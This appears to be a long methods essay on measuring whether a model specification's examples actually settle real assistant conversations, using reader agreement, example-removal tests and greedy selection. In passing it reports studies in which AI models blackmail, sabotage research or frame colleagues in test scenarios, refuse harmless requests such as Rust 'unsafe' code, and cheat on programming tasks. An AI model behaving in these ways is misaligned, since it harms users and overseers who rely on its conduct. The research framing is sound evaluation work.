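The developer draws a random set of conversations that users have agreed to share and cuts each one off where the assistant has to reply. Each reader, a person or a language model, gets the conversation and the full specification with its examples. The reader chooses what the assistant should do from a short list of options, such as answering plainly, answering with a warning, asking a question or declining, and notes the passage that choice is based on.

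The list should also include "the guidance doesn't decide this". In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more. When the models could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended, each model did so in between 48 and 100 percent of comparisons. A forced choice would have made these answers look like firm preferences. Similarly, readers who have to pick an action can seem to agree even when the guidance didn't help them choose.

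Readers should answer before they discuss the case with each other. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, three people judged 40 requests against written policies and agreed on the final labels by consensus. They chose approval or denial for 39, although the policies directly settled only five.

Some agreement is also luck. The three model judges in the stress test by Zhang and colleagues objected to 40 percent of the replies on average. Two judges who objected to 40 percent at random would still agree on 52 percent. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

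κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With an average observed agreement of 72 percent, kappa is 0.20 ÷ 0.48, or 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Kappa describes a whole set of conversations. To rank single conversations, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, use entropy. If p(y) is the share of readers who give answer y, then

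disagreement = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

Five readers who all agree score 0, a split of four to one scores 0.72, and a split of three to two scores 0.97.

He and colleagues tried this on real conversations from WildChat. Five open models judged whether replies complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, at least one did so in more than 85 percent. The models saw one rule at a time, so part of the disagreement probably comes from having to decide whether, for example, a recipe shows concern for humanity. In a full specification, a more specific rule might have decided the case.

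The models disagreed less when the researchers told them how to read the rules, for example narrowly by the wording or broadly by the purpose. The size of the effect depended on the rule and the instruction. A developer who changes these instructions between two rounds therefore can't tell whether a rise in agreement came from better guidance.

### Taking the examples away

Agreement alone doesn't show that the example produced it, so the developer repeats the exercise with the same conversations and rules but without the examples. Model readers can start afresh, but the second round needs different people because the first group will remember the examples.

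If readers give the same answers with and without the example, they could already decide the case from the rules or common sense. If they agree with each other only when they have the example, it helps them settle the case. They might also agree with each other less when they have it, because some copy its verdict and others notice that the facts differ.

Models can copy an example's verdict. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, the recorded outcomes of past cases shifted the decisions of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, toward those outcomes under every public policy tested. The developer can check for this by reversing the verdict in a copy of the example. If the reader then reverses its answer to a question that the rules clearly decide, it is following the verdict rather than the guidance.

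### Changing one fact at a time

The developer now takes a conversation that the example settles and changes a single fact, keeping the rest of the wording the same. Specialists can suggest which facts to change, as lawyers did when Feng and colleagues asked them what would alter their view of a case. Suppose five model readers answer versions of the ibuprofen question as follows.

| Change to the question | Answers with the example | Answers without the example |
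|---|---|---|
| None | 5 answer plainly | 3 answer plainly, 2 warn |
| The pain is in a knee | 5 answer plainly | 3 answer plainly, 2 warn |
| The user is 14 | 3 answer plainly, 2 warn | 3 answer plainly, 2 warn |
| The user takes warfarin | 2 answer plainly, 3 warn | 5 warn |

The example helps when the case is changed to knee pain and makes no difference in the teenager case. It does harm in the warfarin case, where two readers follow it instead of doing what they otherwise would have done. Embedding distances would probably not show where the example stops helping.

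Readers can also say why an example stops helping. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), a method for judging new cases by old ones, the person or model making the decision marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply because a critical aspect differs. The invented assistant's readers could mark examples the same way and name the fact that differs. If several readers name the same fact, the policy team knows what to add to the example.

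This work is slow because making five changes to each of 40 examples produces 200 new questions, and facts can matter in combination, which adds more. It seems sensible to start with the examples that match the most traffic and those where a mistake would be most serious.

### From agreement to a settled share

Once the invented assistant's developer has split coding into four categories, 71.1 percent of its traffic is matched. The developer draws 200 matched and 200 unmatched conversations at random and gives each to three readers. All three agree on 75 percent of the matched conversations and 60 percent of the unmatched ones. If C is the matched share, and a and b are the rates of agreement in the two groups, then

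settled share = C · a + (1 − C) · b

This gives 0.711 × 75 + 0.289 × 60, or about 70.7 percent. The margin of error is about 4.7 points, and nearly all of it comes from the 400 conversations that people or models had to read.

The settled share is almost the same as the matched share, but only by coincidence. The two figures describe different conversations:

| | Readers agree | Readers disagree | Total |
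|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 53.3% | 17.8% | 71.1% |
| Unmatched | 17.3% | 11.6% | 28.9% |
| Total | 70.7% | 29.3% | 100% |

About 60 percent of the traffic on which readers disagree has an example nearby, so a policy team that looked for gaps only among unmatched conversations would miss most of this disagreement.

The developer then repeats the test without the examples, and agreement on the matched conversations falls to 65 percent. The examples therefore add 10 percentage points in that group, or about 7 points across all traffic (0.711 × 10). The rules and the readers' common sense account for the rest of the agreement.

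Using the same 200 conversations in both rounds makes this estimate more precise. Suppose the examples produce agreement on 28 conversations and remove it on 8. The net gain is 20 conversations, or 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. With separate samples for the two rounds, the margin would be about 9 points. The eight conversations where agreement was lost are worth reading, since they probably include cases like the warfarin question.

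The 7 points leave out any help that examples give with conversations far from them. To include it, the developer would also have to test the unmatched group without the examples. If agreement there fell from 60 to 58 percent, that help would add another 0.6 points.

Readers' careless mistakes make guidance look worse than it is. If three readers each misjudge one conversation in 20, all three will get a clear case right only 86 percent of the time. To measure this effect, the developer can mix in some conversations whose answers are explicit in the specification and check how often the readers agree on them.

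### A stress test of model specifications

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues searched for unsettled cases on a much larger scale, using invented requests instead of traffic. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, they had three language models write a request that no reply could answer while fully satisfying both values. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve certain costs, with no caveats.

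The models also wrote two versions of each request in which the user clearly favored one of the values. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios and selected a varied set of 300,000.

Five models from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 then answered. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (a reply that strongly opposes the value) to 6 (one that strongly favors it), and the researchers placed all the replies on that scale. They calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each of the two values and used the larger one to measure disagreement. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

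Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec to find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification. They took 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole spec and labeled each reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A reply failed if at least two judges labeled it non-compliant or ambiguous.

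| Scenarios | All five replies pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column, which shows how often all five replies fail, is the most informative. Five very different replies are more likely to include a bad one, so the rise in the middle column is expected, but they should also be more likely to include a good one. If all five still fail, the document may leave no clear way to comply. All five failed about five times as often in scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly as in random ones. When the researchers sorted the scenarios more finely, all five failed in 0.7 percent of those with low disagreement and 9.7 percent of those with the highest, more than 13 times as often. The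 paper's headline figure of 5 to 13 times more violations comes from these two comparisons.

Some of the failures came from rules that conflict. For example, OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information, so when a request has both a research use and a harmful one, every possible reply may break a rule.

Judges can also pass very different replies to the same request. When one user asked how to build tools for self-defense, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed every reply. Whether such a case counts as settled depends on how finely the readers' list of actions divides the replies, so a developer should keep that list fixed and publish it with the result.

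### What else could explain the results

Models can disagree because of their training even if the text is clear. Seven of the twelve models weren't trained to follow the Model Spec. For the other five, OpenAI says that training can lag behind revisions of the document and can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with it. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models refused a harmless programming request because it mentioned "unsafe" types, a standard feature of Rust, while smaller models helped. They also attribute many of Claude 4 Opus's needless refusals about biology to a separate safety filter, and rewriting a specification wouldn't fix these refusals or the Rust ones.

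The judges' disagreements are better evidence about the text, because the judges were given it. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the reply listed only other subjects. One judge found no falsehood in the reply, while another thought that leaving out well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most came from different readings of the text rather than oversight. But the judges are trained models too, so a developer should have people review at least some of the same conversations.

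Models can agree because they all make the same mistake. For example, all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues say this broke the rule that the assistant should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. They consider the tobacco business plan example directly analogous, because the model is supposed to help there without moralizing, despite a public health concern.

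That analogy is open to dispute. A business plan for a tobacco company doesn't need to say anything false, while the vaccine essay would have to argue against strong evidence. Someone who thinks the example is about not lecturing users will apply it to the essay, but someone who thinks it is about lawful businesses won't. The models all refused, so their responses don't show this disagreement.

The rule's writers can catch mistakes that readers share by recording the intended answer before any reader sees the conversation. If the readers agree with each other but not with the writers, the text is clear but doesn't mean what the writers intended. Using readers with different backgrounds also helps. The five models in He and colleagues' panel came from only three companies, and all five tended to read rules broadly.

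The scenarios also differ from real traffic. Their values came from real conversations, but the researchers paired them at random and told the models to create a conflict, so the share of scenarios that divide the models doesn't measure how often users bring such conflicts. The set lacks some of the worst requests because the models writing the scenarios often refused to produce them. A developer can use stress tests to find unclear passages, but needs a random sample of conversations to estimate how much traffic those passages affect.

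### A parallel in software testing

Programmers have a similar problem with line coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. A test can run a line without checking that the result is right.

Paul and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, give an example from a widely used Java library. According to its documentation, a method called emptyArray returns the same empty array every time. The only test runs all of the method's code, so line coverage is 100 percent, but it checks only that the array is empty. If someone changed the method to create a new array each time, the test would still pass.

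To see how common such gaps are, Paul and Holmes used a language model to list what each of 8,922 methods in ten Java libraries should do, based on the methods' documentation and code. About 93 percent of the 20,729 listed behaviors were correct in a validation check. A model then compared each behavior with the existing tests. At least 17.5 percent of the behaviors had no test, and most of these were in methods with line coverage above 90 percent. Of the methods with perfect line coverage, 38 percent still had a gap.

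A stricter measure, which counts how many small faults planted in the code the tests catch, didn't solve the problem. More than half of the untested behaviors were in methods whose tests caught over 90 percent of planted faults. Tests written by two automatic tools missed 20.6 and 27.1 percent of behaviors, even more than tests written by people.

A high share of matched conversations can mislead in the same way, because a conversation can be near an example that doesn't settle it, just as a test can run a line of code without checking the result. But Paul and Holmes could compare the tests with documentation that stated the right behavior. When an example fails to settle a conversation, the right behavior may not be written down anywhere. The comparison also doesn't hold for unmatched conversations, because a general rule can settle a conversation that is far from every example, while a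 line that never runs hasn't been checked by any test. The 17.5 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how many matched conversations are unsettled.

### Are the examples too easy?

One published criticism of the Model Spec's 2025 revision is that many of its examples are set in convenient circumstances, where several considerations favor the same answer. Such examples don't show readers where the line between helping and refusing is. The critic wanted more examples from inconvenient circumstances, where there is a good reason to help and a good reason to refuse.

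OpenAI, by contrast, describes its examples as often being hard prompts near a decision boundary. Removing the examples would help test which description is right. If readers give the same answers without an example, it was too easy to give them any guidance. By that standard, the tobacco example may well be easy, because the rule above it already decides the case. The shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods is harder, because the rules support both answering and refusing.

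An easy example can still be useful. A model that tends to moralize may get the tobacco plan wrong even when a careful reader has no doubt about it. An easy example can also show the tone OpenAI wants. A developer should therefore compare both the readers' answers and the model's replies with and without each example. An example that changes neither takes up space that a harder one could use.

### Does training carry over to unlike situations?

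So far the readers have had the guidance in front of them. Developers also train models on worked cases and descriptions of the behavior they want, and the models must then apply what they learned to new situations. If models failed more often in situations further from their training cases, distance would be a useful warning even where readers of the guidance agree.

Anthropic has tested whether training on nearby examples prevents misbehavior by agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of tests. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, the rate fell only to 15 percent.

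They then produced new replies in which the assistant also explained its values and the reasons for its actions, using the same kind of scenario. Training on these replies cut the rate to about 3 percent. The scenarios were as close to the test as before, so the improvement came from the content of the replies.

A much less similar set of examples worked just as well. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the assistant never has to act for itself. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice matched the result of 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios with reasons. The quality of the advice was critical. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

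Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on close copies of a blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. They caution that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

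OpenAI has found that good behavior can also spread across topics. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's usual training with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. A second model improved on health tests even though its 5 percent contained no health or science conversations. An embedding would put a question about Crohn's disease far from a programming task, yet training on health conversations improved the model's behavior on programming tasks.

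Other experiments found much weaker transfer. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. Models were trained on documents about all seven of its clauses and then on worked assignments that illustrated only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone apply them.

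A few contrary examples could also undo the training. One model followed the charter in 90 percent of cases where that cost more money. After the researchers changed 2 percent of the worked assignments to favor the cheaper crew, the model followed the charter in 13 percent of such cases, although it could still explain and endorse the charter as well as before. A developer who checks only whether a model can recite its guidance would miss this change. Baines and colleagues used fictional rules and mostly ran each experiment once, so the exact percentages may not apply to a commercial assistant.

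OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar limit. Researchers trained one model on stories about well-behaved AI systems and another on stories about badly behaved ones. The models differed on questions much like the stories, but the difference mostly disappeared in ordinary chat and agent tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that when models were trained on narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, how much the behavior spread to a new prompt depended on the prompt's distance from the training data. The researchers used the model's internal activity to measure that distance, so it may not match distances between embedded summaries.

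The results also don't show that reasons can replace examples. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that training models to reason about varied cases made them safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, and concluded that this generalizes better than a fixed list of rules. The cases included reasoning about what made a reply right or wrong, so the result is consistent with Anthropic's finding.

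Distance from an example is therefore a weak predictor of failure. A change of topic seems to matter less than whether the model has seen anyone apply the relevant rule and whether the examples explain the choice. The invented assistant's results suggest a modest effect on readers, who agreed on 15 percentage points fewer of the unmatched conversations, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The developer can check the effect on the model by having it answer the same 400 conversations and counting how often its answer differs from one the readers agreed on.

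The developer can also add a reason to the ibuprofen example, saying that a plain answer is right because the user mentions no other medicine or illness. If the two readers who had followed the example now warn the user on warfarin, the example has become more useful even though it is no more similar to her question.

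## Choosing which gaps to fill and measuring again

With coding split into four categories, 2,890 of the invented assistant's 10,000 conversations fall in categories that have no guidance example: writing new code (1,200), fixing errors (900), setting up software (600) and agent tasks (190). The policy team could write one example for each category in an afternoon and report 100 percent coverage, but whether that would improve the guidance depends on why each gap exists.

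### Four kinds of gap

The team can leave a common gap unfilled when the answer is already settled. In such a gap, a large cluster of requests has no example nearby, but readers working separately agree on the answer and the model's replies match it. Requests to convert knitting patterns are like this.

Agreement among models is not quite enough to put a gap in this group. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for running many models on the same application, treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and defaults. Disagreement is strong evidence that a case is worth checking. The project first found a wrong translation that had gone unnoticed when it tried a second model to save money and got a different result. Before ignoring a gap that affects thousands of users, the team should include at least one person among the readers.

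A gap is common and open if many users bring up the situation and the readers disagree, or answer that the guidance doesn't settle it. If the developer leaves such a gap open, the people who label training data and the training algorithm end up resolving the conflict between principles, as Mahajan and colleagues point out. Before filling a gap, though, the developer should check whether one reader is just stricter than the others. In the stress test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1 percent of the replies, o3 to 35.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5 percent, so part of their disagreement may reflect Claude's lower threshold. A gap is a better candidate for filling if the same readers disagree much more in that cluster than in others.

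A traffic sample may contain no cases of a rare but serious gap, so the evidence has to come from incident reports, specialists and deliberate tests. Williams and colleagues note that developers pick severe prompts for pre-release tests partly to see what a model does in situations that are very unlikely to appear in real traffic. A targeted search can also find real cases. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, which combines logistic classifiers (simple models that estimate how likely an item is to belong to a category) with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. A serious gap may deserve an example even if three readers agree about it, since they could all be making the same mistake.

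The remaining gaps are artifacts of the category list or the embedding. A gap is an artifact if it disappears with another good embedding model or an equally reasonable list, or if people who see the conversation beside its supposedly distant example find the example relevant. Splitting the coding category may have produced one, so the developer should check whether the two examples about explaining code already help readers with the other 2,700 coding conversations. If they do, the developer needs to fix the matching rule, not the specification.

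### Greedy selection

To decide the order of additions, a developer can use greedy selection: add the example that newly matches the most weighted traffic, recalculate, and repeat. With the traffic shares P(x) and error costs c(x) used for cost-weighted coverage, the gain from adding example e is

gain(e) = Σₓ P(x) · c(x) · 1[e matches x and no earlier example does]

If all errors are equally serious, the invented assistant's developer adds examples about writing new code, fixing errors, setting up software and agent tasks, in that order. Coverage rises from 71.1 percent to 83.1, 92.1, 98.1 and then 100 percent. If an error in an agent task is 20 times as serious as an error elsewhere, the 190 agent conversations count as 3,800 and come first. Any weight above about 6.3 puts them first, so colleagues who disagree about whether the weight should be 10 or 50 can still agree on what to write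 next.

When every conversation belongs to one category, greedy selection gives the best possible result. When coverage is measured by distance, several examples can match the same conversation, and the greedy choice can be a mistake. Suppose there is room for two new examples. Candidate A lies between two subjects and matches 200 conversations from each. Candidate B matches 350 conversations from the first subject, including the 200 that A matches, and candidate C does the same for the second. Greedy selection takes A for its 400 conversations, then gains only 150 from B or C, for a total of 550. Choosing B and C would have matched 700.

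There is a limit to how bad the result can get. Compare greedy selection with the best possible set of k additions. Together, those k additions would make up the whole shortfall, so at least one of them would make up a k-th of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the shortfall, so after k steps greedy selection has matched at least

1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of the new traffic that the best set would match. That is 75 percent for two additions and about 68 percent for four. As k grows, the guarantee falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

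The proof requires that adding an example never lowers the score and that an example's contribution never grows as the set gets larger (a property called submodularity). *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) relies on both conditions when it uses greedy selection to compare a pool of candidate grading criteria with a reference list. After 60 choices, the selected criteria matched 87.6 percent of the reference list, as much as the entire pool could match. Greedy selection of guidance examples is also limited to its pool, so it can't choose an example about caring for a dying relative if nobody has drafted one.

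Ordinary coverage meets both conditions, but some stricter measures don't. If a category needs three examples to count as covered, coverage doesn't rise until the third is added, so greedy selection may never start on that category. The settled share fails both conditions, because an added example can make readers disagree, as the ibuprofen example did for the user on warfarin, and two examples on either side of a line can settle a case that neither settles alone. Spangher and colleagues, who were selecting pieces of a prompt, had not shown that their score met either condition, so they describe greedy selection as a strong heuristic without the usual guarantee.

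### How a higher figure can mislead

Greedy selection picks "writing new code" first because it is the largest unmatched category, even if nobody doubts how to handle it. Suppose the developer gives 100 conversations from each unmatched category to three readers and gets these results.

| Category | Unmatched conversations | Readers agree | Estimated open conversations | Open conversations with agent tasks weighted by 20 |
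|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new code | 1,200 | 80% | 240 | 240 |
| Fixing errors | 900 | 50% | 450 | 450 |
| Setting up software | 600 | 45% | 330 | 330 |
| Agent tasks | 190 | 30% | 133 | 2,660 |

Writing new code would add the most to coverage but ranks third by number of open conversations. Ranking by open conversations also lets the developer include matched clusters where readers disagree, which greedy selection for coverage never picks because their conversations already count as covered.

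Coverage can also mislead a team about which example to write within a category. Suppose an example about installing a popular program lies at the center of the setup cluster and matches 500 of its 600 conversations by distance. It raises coverage by 5 points but resolves no difficult question. An example about installing a program that the user's employer has blocked might match only 15 conversations and add 0.15 points, yet resolve a question on which readers disagreed. A team with a coverage target would have an incentive to write the first example and skip the second. Matching by category doesn't help, since either example would get credit for all 600 conversations.

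One remedy is to set a stricter standard for which examples count toward coverage. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) evaluates tests for customer service agents by the share of policy rules they cover. Almost any benchmark would have nearly complete coverage if a task only had to be relevant to a rule, so the paper counts a rule as covered only when carrying out a task would violate it. For example, one policy lets users change passengers' details but not the number of passengers, so a request to remove a passenger counts. A developer could likewise publish a second coverage figure that includes only examples in which a careful reader might choose the wrong reply.

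Software tests can reach high coverage and still report few bugs. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected faulty programs written by language models and kept 6,066 that were hard to catch. They then built sets of tests by adding any test that raised coverage, until coverage could go no higher. Depending on the measure of coverage, these tests made 32 to 39 percent of the faulty programs behave wrongly, but reported an error for only 1 to 2 percent. Most of the unreported failures were missed because the tests, which language models had also written, contained wrong expected results. The rates would be higher with easier faults. A guidance example could fail in the same way if its recommended reply were copied from what the assistant already does, including its mistakes.

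Coverage can still be a useful guide. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, studied more than 100,000 tests from 11 language models. Coverage was useful for comparing the models' tests when the code was known to be correct and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes, but unreliable when the code might already be wrong. If the same holds for specifications, coverage is a more reliable guide when the team has already checked the rules.

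Publishing the coverage figure may add to the temptation. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan worries that developers under pressure to show that models follow their specifications could write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones. Developers under pressure to show high coverage could similarly define broad categories and choose easy examples.

The best safeguard is to keep some traffic away from the people and programs that choose the examples. The developer can use 5,000 of the 10,000 conversations to find gaps and select examples, then measure coverage on the other 5,000. The smaller sample raises the margin of error only from about 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios like those in their misbehavior tests, its results on separate audits did not improve. They consider such training risky because it makes remaining problems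 harder to detect.

The developer should also fix the embedding model, the distance limit and the category list before selecting any examples. The report should give the settled share beside the matched share. If four additions raise the matched share from 71.1 to 100 percent while the settled share stays near 70.7 percent, readers can see that the new examples settled very little.

### Adding an example or revising a principle

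A team can sometimes address an open gap by clarifying the rules instead of adding an example. Suppose most of the disputes about fixing errors, setting up software and agent tasks come down to whether the assistant may overwrite files without asking. One clear sentence in the rules could answer that question for all three categories, so the team wouldn't need a separate example for each. This may be the better repair, but coverage would stay at 71.1 percent because the team added no examples, and a team that judged its work by coverage would see no improvement.

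OpenAI did this in September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent. It added principles that the assistant should act only within a scope agreed with the user and should prefer reversible actions.

A general principle can work fairly well on its own. Caputo describes an experiment in which researchers trained one model on a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, and others on detailed lists of principles. The single-principle model behaved fairly well and recognized harmful content better than a model trained on human ratings. The detailed lists gave the researchers more control over particular behaviors. Caputo warns that a model given a vague principle will fill in its meaning from its training data, and that the resulting bias may be hard to notice before release.

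The same disagreement came up when Anthropic published its constitution. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* collects suggestions from about 15 people working on AI safety, who wanted more and clearer examples of edge cases, such as what Claude should do if someone has stolen it and is running it illegitimately. One commenter replied that covering every edge case is impossible, and that the constitution is meant to convey a character whose judgment extends to new situations. The author answered that a few more examples would have little downside and would remove needless ambiguity. Both can be right, because adding examples for a few known problems doesn't require listing every edge case.

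A long list of examples can also backfire if the model learns their surface features. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A model given 50 examples in which an assistant asks before deleting a file might ask permission whenever someone mentions a file. Explaining the principles may reduce this risk. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

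A reasonable policy is to revise the principle when readers cite conflicting rules, or when the same question comes up in unrelated clusters. If readers cite the same rule but disagree on how it applies to particular facts, it is better to add an example. The example should state the fact that decides the answer, and a second example can show how the answer changes when that fact is different.

### When to measure again

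OpenAI lists four things that drive most updates to its Model Spec: public feedback, problems found during development and testing (including rules that reasonable people interpret differently), changes in its policies, and new capabilities or products. Regularly comparing the examples with traffic isn't on the list, but it could reveal the kinds of problems that feedback and testing bring up, before anyone complains.

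Each trigger calls for a different measurement. A new tool lets people make requests they couldn't make before, so the developer needs a fresh sample from the people using it. Anthropic learned how much a new use can matter when it moved from chat to agents. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's training in safe behavior was ordinary chat without tools. Such training had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but it was not enough for agents.

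A new group of users, such as teenagers or speakers of another language, needs its own sample, large enough to report separately. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025. A change in policy doesn't alter what users ask, so the developer can keep the old conversations and repeat only the matching and the readers' test. Before releasing a new model, the developer can also replay the open conversations with it. OpenAI says that replaying old conversations has revealed new kinds of misbehavior before release. However, a replay can't include requests that depend on a tool users didn't have.

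Guidance also needs pruning. OpenAI's August 2026 revision removed advice meant for models that didn't yet reason before answering. The team can likewise drop old examples that made no difference in the removal test, even if coverage falls.

When a figure changes, the developer should work out whether the traffic or the guidance caused it. Suppose the invented assistant reaches 100 percent coverage with its four additions, and then purchases, which no example covers, grow to 10 percent of traffic. If the rest of the traffic keeps its proportions, coverage falls to 90 percent. The original 40 examples alone would now cover 64 percent, so the four additions still add 26 points.

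### What a published figure should state

Guo and Wolfe set a good standard in their report on how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They state the limits of their tests and explain how they graded replies. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was at least 6. With these details, an outsider can dispute any of their choices or repeat the test with different ones.

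Coverage figures need the same detail, because percentages can't be compared without it. Chan cautions that the difference between 95 and 98 percent adherence may mean little, and that two developers' results may not be comparable even when they concern the same behavior. Some details, such as the metrics a company monitors for abuse, could help attackers, so a developer may have to share them only with selected outsiders. The rest can fit in a short table like this one, which describes the invented assistant before the four additions.

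| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guidance | Version and date of the specification; 40 examples |
| Traffic | Dates, products and exclusions; the sampled products carry 70% of all traffic |
| Sample | 10,000 conversations, one per user |
| Matching rule | At least one example in the same category; 12 categories, with published definitions |
| Labeling | Model, prompt and error rates from human checks |
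| Coverage | 71.1%, with a margin of 0.9 points; 66.1% if a category needs three examples |
| Possible coverage of all traffic | 50% to 80%, before sampling error |
| Weights | None; 52.2% if agent tasks count 20 times |
| Kinds of situation absent from the sample | About 3% of traffic |
| Settled share | 70.7%, with a margin of 4.7 points; three readers and 400 conversations |
| Selection | The team chose no examples using this sample |
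| Previous figure | 98.1% with coding as one category; 71.1% with the current categories |
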